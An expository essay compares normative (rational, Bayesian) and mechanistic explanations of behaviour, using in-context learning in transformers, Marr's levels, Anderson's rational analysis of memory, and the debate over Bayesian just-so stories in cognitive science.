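# Judging normative and mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour

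## Two ways to explain what a network does

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers from examples, and no programmer writes the rules the finished program follows. Researchers explain the behaviour of such a program in two main ways. A normative explanation presents the behaviour as the best, or nearly the best, response to a task, given the available data and the network's limits. A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal parts and operations that produce the behaviour. Cognitive scientists have long disputed the merits of the same two approaches to the human mind.

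Both approaches can be used to explain the results of a small experiment in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fixed a set of urns in advance, each with its own mix of ball types. For every training sequence, they picked one urn at random, drew balls from it with replacement, and trained a small network to predict each ball from the ones before it. With a moderate number of urns, the network first learns to predict well even for urns outside the training set, then loses that ability as training on the same urns continues. With few urns, it memorises them almost at once, and with very many it often keeps predicting well for new urns until training stops.

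Memorising the training urns almost always gives better predictions on the training sequences, so it is odd that a more general ability appears at all. It is also odd that more training then destroys that ability.

### Weights, activations and learning from context

The networks in this experiment are transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words in a language model, balls here) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next, which is called next-token prediction.

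The network's weights are its adjustable settings, which only training changes. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes from a particular input, so they differ from one sequence to the next. Training runs sequences through the network, measures its errors with a single number, the training loss, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In next-token prediction, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next.

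A network with fixed weights can still use the examples in its input to improve its predictions, which is called in-context learning. After seeing thirty balls, most of them red, a well-trained urn network gives red a high probability, even though its weights have not changed since the first ball. The urn puzzle is about how slow learning in the weights first builds and then undoes the fast learning that happens within a single sequence.

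The same pattern appears outside urn tasks. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, gave transformers eight labelled images of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label of a matching image in the sequence or store the pairing in its weights. To tell which it did, they tested the networks on sequences with labels reassigned at random, where only copying beats the chance rate of 50%. Accuracy on that test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept going down. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million. Copying alone was enough to label every training sequence correctly, so failure in training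 can't explain why the network stops copying.

### What, when, how and why

Wurgaft and colleagues sort the research on in-context learning by the question it answers. Researchers study *what* strategy a network follows by comparing its predictions with those of candidate strategies, and *when* it adopts that strategy by varying the training and the data. Singh and colleagues, for instance, found that a penalty on large weights reduced the fading of in-context learning and perhaps removed it, and that more character classes slowed it down. Such results help in deciding how long to train, but they don't explain why in-context learning fades.

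To find out *how* a network carries out its strategy, one has to trace the strategy to parts of the network. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) does this for a fading of the same kind, in which another strategy eventually replaces an in-context one. The two strategies compete but share some of their circuitry. In the paper's set-up, the in-context strategy could not emerge quickly on its own and depended on the slow growth of the other strategy at the same time.

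Wurgaft and colleagues divide the remaining question, *why*, into three. Why does a network learn a general solution when memorising would score better in training? If it lacks the capacity to memorise, why does it learn the solution that matches the true process behind the data rather than some other imperfect one? And why does the general solution appear first and later get replaced?

A mechanistic explanation of one network may not apply to another. In the image-labelling task, the copying relies on an induction head, a component that finds an earlier match in the sequence and copies what followed it. The urn networks have a single layer and never form induction heads, but they show the same rise and fall. Wurgaft and colleagues take this as a reason to look for an explanation that does not depend on particular mechanisms. The reason is fair but limited. The urn result rules out induction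 heads as the general cause, but both tasks could still share some other mechanism. Wurgaft and colleagues offer no mechanistic account of their own.

### Bayes' rule with two urns

The answer to the *what* question rests on Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability given evidence. Suppose there are only two urns, both filled with red and blue balls. The first is 20% red and the second is 80% red. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws red, red, red, blue from it, putting each ball back before drawing the next. Which urn did the balls come from?

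$$P(\text{urn} \mid \text{balls}) = \frac{P(\text{balls} \mid \text{urn}) \times P(\text{urn})}{P(\text{balls})}$$

The prior, $P(\text{urn})$, is the probability of each urn before any ball appears, which is one half. The likelihood, $P(\text{balls} \mid \text{urn})$, is the probability of these draws if they came from that urn. For the first urn it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064, and for the second 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1024. The posterior is the probability of each urn after the draws. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior for the second urn is 0.1024 / (0.1024 + 0.0064), or about 94%. To predict the next ball, the reasoner averages the two urns' chances of red, weighting each by that urn's posterior. This gives 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about a 76% chance of red.

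A second reasoner differs only in its prior. It has no list of urns and treats every proportion of red, from none to all, as equally likely. Bayes' rule then amounts to adding one to the number of reds, adding two to the number of draws, and dividing the first total by the second. After the same four balls, the answer is 4/6, about 67%. Both reasoners apply Bayes' rule correctly.

The two reasoners make very different predictions about a new urn. If half its balls are red and twenty draws give twelve reds and eight blues, the first reasoner, who allows for only two urns, becomes over 99% sure that this is the second one and puts the chance of red at about 80%. The second reasoner puts it at 59%, much closer to the true 50%. Wurgaft and colleagues call the first kind of reasoner the memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training, and the second kind the generalising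 predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution from which those tasks came. The urn network's predictions resemble the generalising predictor's at first and the memorising predictor's later.

### Marr's three levels

The distinction between *why* and *how* predates transformers. David Marr (1982), who studied vision, argued that we must understand any information-processing system at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

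The top level is the computational theory, which covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing and should not change the price of anything else. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each. Buying an item and returning it should cost nothing overall. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the school method of adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a cash register, though the hardware is quite different.

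Marr calls it a mathematical theorem that the shoppers' rules define addition, but they don't quite do so. A till that cubed each price, summed the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy every rule, yet it would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. If we add the rule that an item costing one cent adds one cent to any bill, addition is the only operation that fits for prices in whole cents. Marr's larger point survives, but an argument from a task to its single correct solution is only as strong as the statement of the task, which someone has to choose.

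The levels constrain one another only loosely. In the two-urn problem, one program could multiply out both likelihoods ball by ball and then apply Bayes' rule. Another could store a single number, reds minus blues, because the odds in favour of the second urn are 4 raised to that number. After three reds and a blue, the odds are 4² = 16 to 1, which is the same 94%. The two programs make identical predictions on every sequence, so finding out which one is running requires other evidence, such as what the program stores.

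Marr had seen this looseness in his own work on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the images in two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain did not use their first algorithm. They proposed another but kept the same computational theory.

Marr nevertheless considered the top level the critical one. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone, because the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. But he did not think that every phenomenon needs all three levels. Physical mechanism mainly explains the afterimage that follows a stare at a light bulb. Some neural circuit with two stable states must also play a part when the Necker cube, a line drawing, flips between two apparent orientations, but few people would accept an explanation that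 left out the two equally plausible cubes it depicts.

Marr's top level covers *what* a system does and *why*, and the lower two cover *how*. The scheme has no obvious place for *when* a system uses a given strategy, since a cash register, Marr's example, does not change its strategy over time.

### Normative and mechanistic explanation

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's levels to networks. They point out that the computational level, which concerns what a system is for, is easier to study in a network than in vision because the network's designers wrote its training objective. But knowing the objective does not always settle which task to judge the network on. In the urn experiment, the memorising predictor is the best solution for the training urns, while the generalising predictor is the best solution for the wider population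 of urns. Whether the early network behaves optimally therefore depends on which task is used to judge it.

A normative explanation belongs to Marr's top level but makes a stronger claim than he usually did. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) say that Marr wanted to characterise the function a system computes, while Bayesian modellers of the mind characterise the function it *should* compute and assume that the real system comes close. This section uses "normative" in the second sense. Explaining behaviour normatively means specifying a task, the data and the limits, working out the best response to them, and showing that the behaviour matches it. Wurgaft and colleagues take this approach from rational analysis, a method the psychologist John Anderson devised for human thought.

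Here, "should" and "normative" refer to the best solution to a task, not to morality, and the task may be one that nobody using the network cares about. A normative explanation can therefore account for a mistake. Ku and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4, now an old language model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had predicted errors of this kind from the training objective, reasoning that a system built to predict text will favour common strings. "30" is presumably more common in text than "29".

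A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, the operations they perform and the organisation that lets them produce the behaviour together. Bechtel and Shagrir stress the organisation because the same parts arranged differently would do something else. In a transformer, the parts may be single components such as induction heads or patterns spread over many activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it misleading at best to say that mechanistic work looks inside a network while normative work looks at behaviour from outside. Behaviour helps show what needs a mechanistic explanation and can guide the search for one, as it did when perception experiments counted against Marr and Poggio's first algorithm. The two kinds of explanation differ in what they claim about the network, but both may draw on the same observations.

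A normative and a mechanistic explanation can also both be true of the same system. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a brainstem circuit that turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. The circuit computes an integral, which is the right computation because position is the integral of velocity. Learning which neurons do the integrating, and how, would not make that explanation false. Ku and colleagues add that a Bayesian optimum can be informative even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because departures from the optimum show where behaviour needs explaining at another level.

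So the two kinds of explanation need not compete, but it is harder to say what would make either of them good. Accurate prediction is not enough by itself. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) recalls the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between models that only describe and predict a phenomenon and models that explain it. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) notes that philosophers of science have no agreed account of explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the tools for observing a network's insides have improved and attention is now shifting to how such observations support a claim about mechanism.

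Normative and mechanistic explanations answer different questions, *why* and *how*, but some of the same tests can apply to both. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) sets out a pragmatist view on which an explanation is an answer to a question, and what counts as a good answer depends on the context in which someone asks. One could infer that the two kinds of explanation share no standards. But physicists and historians also ask different questions, and neither may adjust their account after the fact to fit whatever they find. Someone who explains the urn network normatively chooses a prior and a task, while someone who explains it mechanistically chooses which activations to treat as a part and what function to assign to it. Either could make those choices so freely that the explanation would fit any behaviour. Which standards, then, apply to both kinds of explanation, and what must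 each show that the other need not?

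## Rational analysis and process models in cognitive science

By 1990 John Anderson had spent years developing a detailed theory of mental mechanisms, and he had come to doubt that experiments could show whether such theories were right. Psychologists usually explained a result with a process model, which describes the steps and representations a mind uses to produce a response. But very different process models can predict the same responses. *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anderson's complaint that psychologists were drawing their explanations from "an infinite grab bag of mechanisms".

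Anderson's answer was to look outside the head first. If human behaviour suits its environment, then someone who knows the environment and the person's goals can predict a good deal without knowing the machinery. Anderson (2025), in *Rational Analysis*, sets out the method in six steps:

1. State precisely the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
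3. Assume as little as possible about computational limits.
4. Derive the best behaviour, given those goals, that environment and those limits.
5. Compare the prediction with experimental results.
6. If the prediction is off, revise and repeat.

The list leaves open what to revise when a prediction fails. It could be the goals, the environment or the limits.

### A rational analysis of memory

Anderson and Milson applied the method to human memory in 1989 to explain three well-known effects: people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, they remember better with practice, and the spacing of practice affects how well they remember.

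The classic forgetting data come from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in the nineteenth century learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, fitted his results with a power function, in which $T$ is the delay in hours:

$$\text{percentage saved} = 47.56 \times T^{-0.126}$$

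On this curve, each doubling of the delay removes about 8% of the remaining saving. An exponential curve, which would remove a constant share every hour, fits the data badly.

Anderson and Milson assumed that the goal of memory is to make the right memories available when a person needs them. Searching uses resources, so a good system can't keep everything equally available. Let $C$ be the cost of considering a memory, $G$ the value of retrieving one the person needs, and $p$ the probability that the person needs this memory now. The best search starts with the memories most likely to be useful and stops when $C > pG$. This order of search is the only computational assumption in the analysis, and Anderson and Schooler point out that a parallel process could have the same effect.

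To describe the environment, Anderson and Milson adapted a mathematical model of library borrowing. Some books attract more readers than others, and a book's popularity can rise and fall. They assumed that demand for memories behaves the same way.

A toy calculation shows how forgetting and practice effects follow. Suppose each memory has its own fixed chance of being useful each day, and most of these chances are low. With one convenient prior, Bayes' rule estimates a memory's chance as $(n + 1)/(t + 20)$, where $n$ is the number of days on which the person used the memory and $t$ is the number of days that have passed. (The reasoner in the urn problem who had no list of urns used a rule of the same form.) For a memory with one use, the chance that the person needs it is 2/30, or 6.7%, after 10 days and 2/60, or 3.3%, after 40. If $C$ is 1 and $G$ is 25, search stops at 4%, so the person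 loses the memory after day 30. If the person had used it on five days, the chance after 40 days would be 6/60, or 10%, and the memory would last until day 130. In Anderson and Milson's analysis, noise in the estimates turns this sharp cut-off into a gradual decline.

The toy version can't produce the spacing effect, because it counts uses and ignores when they happened. The full model can, because it allows popularity to change. A book borrowed five times in one week last year was probably a passing craze, whereas one borrowed five times over the whole year may still have readers. In a 1976 experiment by Glenberg, people studied an item twice and then took a test. They did better on an early test when the two study sessions were close together, and on a late test when the sessions were far apart.

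Anderson and Schooler admit that library users aren't a good stand-in for human memory, so they turned to data from people's real environments. They treated each word in a *New York Times* headline as a demand on a reader's memory, each word spoken to a child as a demand on the child's, and each e-mail Anderson received as a demand on his memory of the sender. The headlines covered 730 days and the e-mails nearly five years. In each source, they used 100 days or utterances to predict what would appear in the next day or utterance.

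The chance that a word or sender would appear rose in proportion to how often it had appeared in the window. The odds fell as a power function of the time since its last appearance, with exponents of 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for e-mail. Among items that had appeared exactly twice, all three sources showed the same crossover as Glenberg's experiment.

This is good evidence that the environment has the right shape, but weaker evidence about the amount of forgetting, since Ebbinghaus's exponent was 0.126. Anderson and Schooler did not expect the exponents to match, because in their analysis recall is itself a power function of the odds of needing a memory, and nobody has fixed that function's exponent in advance. Their comparison therefore tests the form of the curves but not the rate. Anderson says the early databases were too small for quantitative predictions, and that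 later work with Twitter and Reddit data led to precise predictions and changes in the model.

Schooler and Anderson (1993), in *Recency and Context*, tested a prediction that failed. In the rational analysis, the odds of needing a memory are the odds given its history multiplied by a factor for the current context. "AIDS", for instance, appeared in 1.8% of the headlines they studied but in 75% of those containing "virus", so "virus" raises its probability about 41 times. If history and context are independent, a strong cue should multiply the odds by the same amount however long ago the word last appeared. This held in the headlines and in speech to children, but not in people's recall. Across three experiments, recall faded more slowly after a strong cue than after a weak one, with exponents of 0.12 and 0.22, though the difference was only marginally significant. The difference was clearer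 in a fourth experiment, with exponents of 0.45 and 0.65.

Even so, the odds from the headlines accounted for 94% of the variance in the first three experiments, so a model can fit the data this well even when its one prediction about how two causes combine is wrong.

### A process model of the same effects

Several psychologists had already proposed a process model of forgetting, practice and spacing. In this model, the mind links each memory to the context in which it was learned, roughly the surroundings and state of mind at the time. Context gradually changes, and people forget because the context at the test no longer resembles the one at study. Practice helps because each repetition adds links. Widely spaced sessions link the memory to different contexts, so a late test is more likely to match one of them.

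The drifting-context model correctly predicts the direction of all three effects. But according to Anderson and Schooler, it does not predict that the curves are power functions, and they and others had tried without success to find a version that does. Anderson's 1982 process theory produced power-function learning, but it implied that the exponents for practice and forgetting should add up to one, and no experiment confirmed this. Context drift also does not explain why recall should depend on context at all. In the rational analysis, recall depends on context because context helps predict what a person will need.

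Anderson and Schooler's rational analysis is an as-if model, which predicts behaviour without claiming that the system carries out the model's computations. They claim only that whatever memory does parallels a correct statistical inference. Because the analysis leaves out the mechanism, it cannot help answer questions such as which memories a particular brain injury would destroy. Anderson and Schooler did add a formula for the strength of a memory, which sums the strengths left by each exposure. Each of these strengths fades as a power function, more slowly if a long gap came before the exposure. The formula reproduces the curves, but they still thought that an explanation of the underlying process would have to be neural.

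Anderson later used the rational analysis to build ACT-R, a process model that describes cognition step by step. Its rule for how available a memory is comes from the analysis of need. Given such work, he writes that the either/or opposition between the two approaches has disappeared. That seems right as a matter of method, but a claim about how memory works still needs different evidence from a claim that it is adapted to the environment. ACT-R could have the correct rule for availability even if the rule's fit with the environment were a coincidence.

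### What "because it is optimal" has to show

Following the philosopher David Danks (2008), Fleig-Goldstein holds that such an explanation requires showing that the behaviour is X, that X is optimal, and that the system does X because X is optimal.

Whether a behaviour counts as optimal depends on the environment we assume. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The logically correct choice is the vowel and the odd number, but fewer than 10% of people choose those two. Most turn over the vowel and the even number. Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that people treat the task as gathering evidence on whether two properties go together. If both properties are rare, the popular choice is the most informative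 one. In *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, Chater and Oaksford (2000) conclude more generally that many apparent errors come from judging people by the wrong formal theory.

The model fits the data well if the two properties have probabilities of 0.22 and 0.27. But Reijula's *How could a rational analysis model explain?* points out that Oaksford and Chater defended the rarity assumption with plausible arguments, not measurements. The memory case has stronger empirical support from Anderson and Schooler's data on headlines and e-mails.

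A behaviour can be optimal without occurring because it is optimal. Suppose a shop owner closes at five because her last bus leaves at ten past. Hardly anyone comes by after five, so closing then also earns her the most money. But profit doesn't explain her closing time, because she would stay open and lose money if the bus ran later, and she would still close at five if a new office block brought evening customers.

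Human forgetting could be like that. If a memory left many physical traces, each fading exponentially but at its own speed, their total would drop fast and then slowly, much like a power function. A brain with such traces would forget in roughly the observed pattern whatever its environment. Anderson and Schooler believe that the environment shaped memory, but they concede that one could still argue that the match between the two is an "accidental correlation".

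To rule that out, one needs to know what would happen in a different environment. Reijula argues that a close fit across many different conditions would be rather strong evidence that people perform optimally, but adds that existing models rarely use such data. An appeal to evolution can't replace this evidence, because natural selection only has to favour a design over its rivals, and the favoured design may be far from optimal. Researchers studying an artificial network have an advantage because they can change the training data and retrain it.

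Reijula also suggests a more modest reading of many rational models, as explanations of how the best behaviour depends on the environment. That relationship is worth knowing even if people behave differently, but it doesn't explain what people do.

### Four uses of an optimality claim

Researchers who call human memory optimal are not always trying to explain it. Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes several uses of optimality, borrowing some of the distinctions from a debate about adaptation in biology. One is the explanatory claim that people forget as they do because forgetting that way is optimal. Another is the empirical claim that memory comes close to the optimum, whatever the reason. A third use is methodological. A researcher may begin with the optimal model because it is a good place to start looking, and this approach can still be useful if people turn out to be far from optimal.

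Fleig-Goldstein proposes using optimality to gather evidence. The researcher works out the optimal behaviour, finds where people depart from it, and looks for a limit on their resources that would explain the gap. Adding that limit to the model gives a new optimum and usually leaves a new, smaller gap. Each round can reveal something about people's cognitive mechanisms. Anderson's original method, by contrast, gives no guidance on what to do next when a researcher has revised the goals and the environment and the model still doesn't fit.

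Fleig-Goldstein draws a comparison with Newtonian astronomy, where departures from predicted orbits became evidence about what else was in the solar system. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by asking what unseen body could be disturbing the orbit of Uranus. But when Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Similarly, a gap between people's behaviour and the optimum is evidence for a particular mental limit only if that limit also appears elsewhere.

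There are many gaps between optimal and actual behaviour to study. In one kind of experiment, people watch moving dots and judge whether more of them are going left or right, earning rewards for correct answers. They gather more evidence before answering than they would under the rule that earns the most reward per second, even though psychologists often say that people think too little and decide too fast.

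### The best program for a limited machine

That result comes from the review by Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, who build limits into the definition of the best behaviour. Anderson's method keeps assumptions about limits to a minimum, but exact solutions to many everyday problems would take more computation than a brain could perform. Resource-rational analysis looks for the best solution among those that the system's limited resources allow. For a single decision, Lieder and Griffiths score each strategy $s$ by the value of its likely result, less the cost of the time and mental effort it uses:

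$$s^{*} = \underset{s \in S}{\arg\max}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{value of result} \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid s]\Big)$$

$S$ is the set of strategies the brain can carry out, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what might happen, and "arg max" selects the strategy with the highest score.

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, start from the machine. They specify a machine $M$, the set $\mathcal{P}_M$ of programs it can run, the environments $E$ to which it has adapted, and a utility function $U$ that scores how well things go. The best program is then

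$$P^{*} = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_M}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim (\langle M, P\rangle,\, E)}\big[U(h)\big]$$

where $h$ is a history, the sequence of observations and actions that results when machine $M$ runs program $P$ in environment $E$. In words, one runs every available program in every relevant environment, averages the scores, and keeps the winner.

The two urns are again equally likely, and their balls are 20% and 80% red. A correct guess about the urn earns 100 points, and each second of work subtracts one point. Three machines differ only in how long they take to process a ball. Each must fix in advance whether to draw one, three or five balls, and it guesses the urn that matches the majority colour drawn.

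| Balls drawn | Correct guesses | Score at 1 second per ball | Score at 3 seconds | Score at 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80.0% | 79.0 | 77.0 | **74.0** |
| Three | 89.6% | 86.6 | **80.6** | 71.6 |
| Five | 94.2% | **89.2** | 79.2 | 64.2 |

The fastest machine should draw five balls, the middle one three and the slowest only one. The slowest machine then guesses wrong one time in five. It could be right 94% of the time if it drew more balls, but at its speed that would be a mistake. An observer who didn't know the machines' speeds would wrongly think it careless.

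The answer changes if the machines can also run a program that draws until one colour leads by two and then guesses. This program is right 94.1% of the time and needs fewer than three balls on average, so it beats every program in the table on all three machines. It is hardly more complicated, since it only has to store the number of reds minus the number of blues. Which program is best therefore depends on which programs the theorist lets the machine run. Unless there is separate evidence about what the machine can do, the theorist is free to adjust that list to fit the data.

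Lewis and colleagues try to constrain such choices. They select the best program by its utility alone, not by its fit to the behaviour being explained, although researchers may use data to estimate some of the machine's parameters. They also suggest that including a limit needs to be justified. If the best behaviour of an unlimited agent already matches what people do, the match provides no evidence for the limit. They admit that even when an explanation of this kind succeeds, one with a different machine or environment might match the behaviour equally well.

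One of their examples compares two machines on the same task. People hear a tone and see a pattern, and must name the pitch aloud and then press a button for the pattern. They earn more for speed but lose points if they respond in the wrong order. One machine, based on ACT-R, can select only one response at a time, while the other, based on a theory called EPIC, can select several at once. The goals and the environment are the same for both, so any difference between their best programs comes from the machinery. Comparing those programs' response times with people's can help decide between the two theories of mechanism.

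Both frameworks therefore derive a process model from an argument about what is best, which Anderson's original method did not attempt. Neither requires people to solve the equations in their heads. Lewis and colleagues distinguish the computation needed to run the best program, which the person does, from the computation needed to find it, which the theorist does. But some process must also have found the program for the person. Lieder and Griffiths credit evolution, learning and cognitive development, but do not expect a perfect result because these processes are also limited. They think it is too early to say how resource-rational people are, and they present the approach as a way of turning assumptions about goals and limits into precise models. The equations are based on the assumption that people use a strategy because it is the best one available to them, so solving them does not test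 whether this is true.

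## The dispute over whether rational models explain

In the two decades after Anderson set out his method, psychologists and neuroscientists increasingly used Bayes' rule to work out the best response to a task. Many concluded that people come close to that response in vision, movement, language and everyday judgement. Critics replied that these researchers relied on convenient assumptions and ignored how minds work. The sharpest exchanges came in 2011 and 2012.

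### Assumptions that can fit any behaviour

A "just-so story", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, is an explanation invented to suit a known fact. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, apply the phrase to much of the research on optimal minds. Their argument has three premises:

1. The predictions of a Bayesian model depend on its prior, its likelihoods and its utility function.
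2. Researchers often choose these after seeing the data, without independent evidence for them.
3. With that much freedom, someone can find a Bayesian model on which almost any behaviour is optimal.

The conclusion is that a good fit provides little evidence that people behave optimally, and little evidence that their minds carry out Bayesian calculations.

One of their examples is the perception of speed. People judge a moving pattern to be slower when its contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002 Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained the illusion by assuming that low contrast makes the visual evidence noisier and that the visual system has a prior favouring slow movement. The prior has more influence on perceived speed when the evidence is noisier.

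Some invented numbers show how this works. Let $m$ be the speed that the eyes measure and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in that measurement. Let the prior be a bell curve centred on zero with variance $\tau^2$. The best estimate of the speed is then

$$\hat{v} = m \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose $\tau^2$ is 100 and the measured speed is 10 degrees per second. At high contrast, with a noise variance of 4, the estimate is 9.6. At low contrast, with a variance of 25, it falls to 8.0, so the same movement looks slower.

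Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the slow prior. Later experiments found that fast patterns often look *faster* at low contrast, which the slow prior can't explain. Stocker and Simoncelli responded that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit such results. If the prior around 20 degrees per second behaves like a bell curve centred on 30, again with a variance of 100, the estimate for a measured speed of 20 is 20.4 at high contrast and 22.0 at low contrast. The revised model fits, but Bowers and Davis point out that the prior was revised only because of the data.

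In general, the most probable speed equals the measured speed plus $\sigma^2$ times the slope of the logarithm of the prior at that point. Estimates are therefore too low where the prior falls and too high where it rises. This means that a researcher who is free to choose the prior can find, for almost any set of errors, one that makes them optimal.

But this freedom has a limit. If the prior stays fixed and the noise is modest, lowering the contrast can enlarge an error at a given speed but can't reverse it. If a pattern looked too slow at medium contrast and too fast at low contrast, that would count against the model, unless someone also changed the likelihood. Weiss and colleagues had already adjusted the likelihood by adding a function that converts actual contrast into perceived contrast, because it improved the fit.

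Researchers have similar freedom in choosing a utility function. Football goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested in 2009 that jumping early is optimal if the utility function includes how goalkeepers feel, because conceding a goal feels worse after standing still. Bowers and Davis find this plausible but uninformative, because if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, using a utility function that counted only goals.

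Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that the critics have confused models with a framework. A particular Bayesian model can fail like any other hypothesis. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and it can't be refuted directly, just as no single experiment could refute the germ theory of disease. It survives if it keeps producing useful models. They add that psychologists who model the mind with neural networks also have many free choices, including the architecture, learning algorithm and training set, and that Bayesian modellers at least have to state theirs openly.

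Both sides used Dennis Norris's Bayesian Reader, a model of reading, as evidence. People recognise common words faster, and their speed tracks the logarithm of a word's frequency. Griffiths and colleagues note that network modellers put a logarithm into their models because it fits, whereas the Bayesian Reader explains the pattern by using word frequency as the prior. Bowers and Davis note that Norris also used the prior to account for the effects of the age at which people learn a word and of flashing the word for 50 milliseconds beforehand. He and his colleagues also revised the scheme for coding letters more than once. Both descriptions of the model are fair. Anyone can check the frequency prior by counting words in texts, but the later adjustments had no comparable support, and a single verdict on the whole model would miss that difference.

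The best answer to the charge that rational models are too flexible is to measure the prior, so that researchers can't tune it to people's answers. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students questions such as how long a man would live if he was now 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. They took the prior from actual life expectancies, and the students' answers often matched the optimal prediction. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei then fitted the results equally well with a rule that used only two remembered cases, although the Bayesian model did better in later experiments. Bowers and Davis suggest an even simpler process, in which students know that men live to about 75, give roughly that answer for the younger men, and add a few years to the ages of the older ones. Measuring the prior therefore doesn't show how the students arrived at their answers.

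In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) say they objected to advocates advertising Bayesian models as having fewer free choices than other models. They deny having said that Bayesian models have more. They agree that a framework should be judged by how productive it is, but they doubt that a model's success supports its prior and likelihoods, since a different set might fit just as well.

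### What Bayesian modellers are claiming

The dispute was partly about what Bayesians had claimed. Bowers and Davis distinguish methodological Bayesians, who use the optimal solution as a benchmark and take no view on what goes on in the mind, from theoretical Bayesians, who hold that the mind carries out or approximates Bayesian computations. By their definition, a mind that did so would have to store priors as probability distributions, estimate likelihoods from incoming data, multiply the two, and repeat this for at least some alternative hypotheses.

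Griffiths and colleagues suspect that theoretical Bayesians, so defined, may not exist. They say that most modellers are close to the methodological position, and that a process can approximate Bayesian answers without performing Bayesian calculations. Their example is an exemplar model, a traditional process model in which people compare a new case with remembered ones. Suppose a person remembers many past urns. When she sees new balls, each remembered urn influences her guess according to how closely its contents resemble them. She remembers more urns of the common kinds, so those kinds influence her guess more, as a prior would require. Her answer comes close to the Bayesian one even though she has never stored or multiplied a probability.

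The rejoinder quotes leading Bayesian researchers who seem to claim more than this. Tenenbaum, Griffiths and colleagues wrote in 2011 of work on "pushing Bayesian models down through the algorithmic and implementation levels". Much of the confusion comes from the word "approximate", which can mean that a mind approximates Bayesian *answers*, as the exemplar model does, or Bayesian *operations*. Evidence for the first is not by itself evidence for the second.

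They also disagreed about what counts as an answer to *why*. Bowers and Davis distinguish the claim that people act as they do because it is optimal from the claim that people are rational given certain assumptions. The second kind of claim can make sense of an apparent mistake. For example, more patients accept a treatment with an 80% survival rate than one with a 20% mortality rate, although both rates describe the same outcome. Their choice could be reasonable if they assume that a doctor who mentions survival is implicitly recommending the treatment. Griffiths and colleagues reply that only the second kind of claim is well posed, because behaviour can be optimal only relative to a stated problem and set of assumptions. That seems right, and the urn networks discussed earlier illustrate it. It also makes the flexibility objection more serious, because most of the explanation then depends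 on the assumptions.

### Whether a rational model may ignore mechanism

A year before the exchange with Bowers and Davis, Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, had attacked attempts to explain cognition from rational principles alone. They compared this approach with behaviourism, the movement in psychology that explained behaviour by stimuli and rewards and declined to theorise about what happened in between. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

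1. Bayes' rule itself is conceptually trivial, so a Bayesian model owes its power to the hypotheses it includes and the algorithm that approximates its predictions.
2. Evidence about mental processes could constrain those choices, and so could measurements of the environment.
3. Rational modellers generally use neither.
4. Their models therefore can't offer substantive explanations until researchers develop them together with accounts of mechanism.

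They call the approach they reject "Fundamentalism" and recommend an alternative, "Enlightenment", in which modellers also study the representations that Bayesian inference works on and the processes that carry it out.

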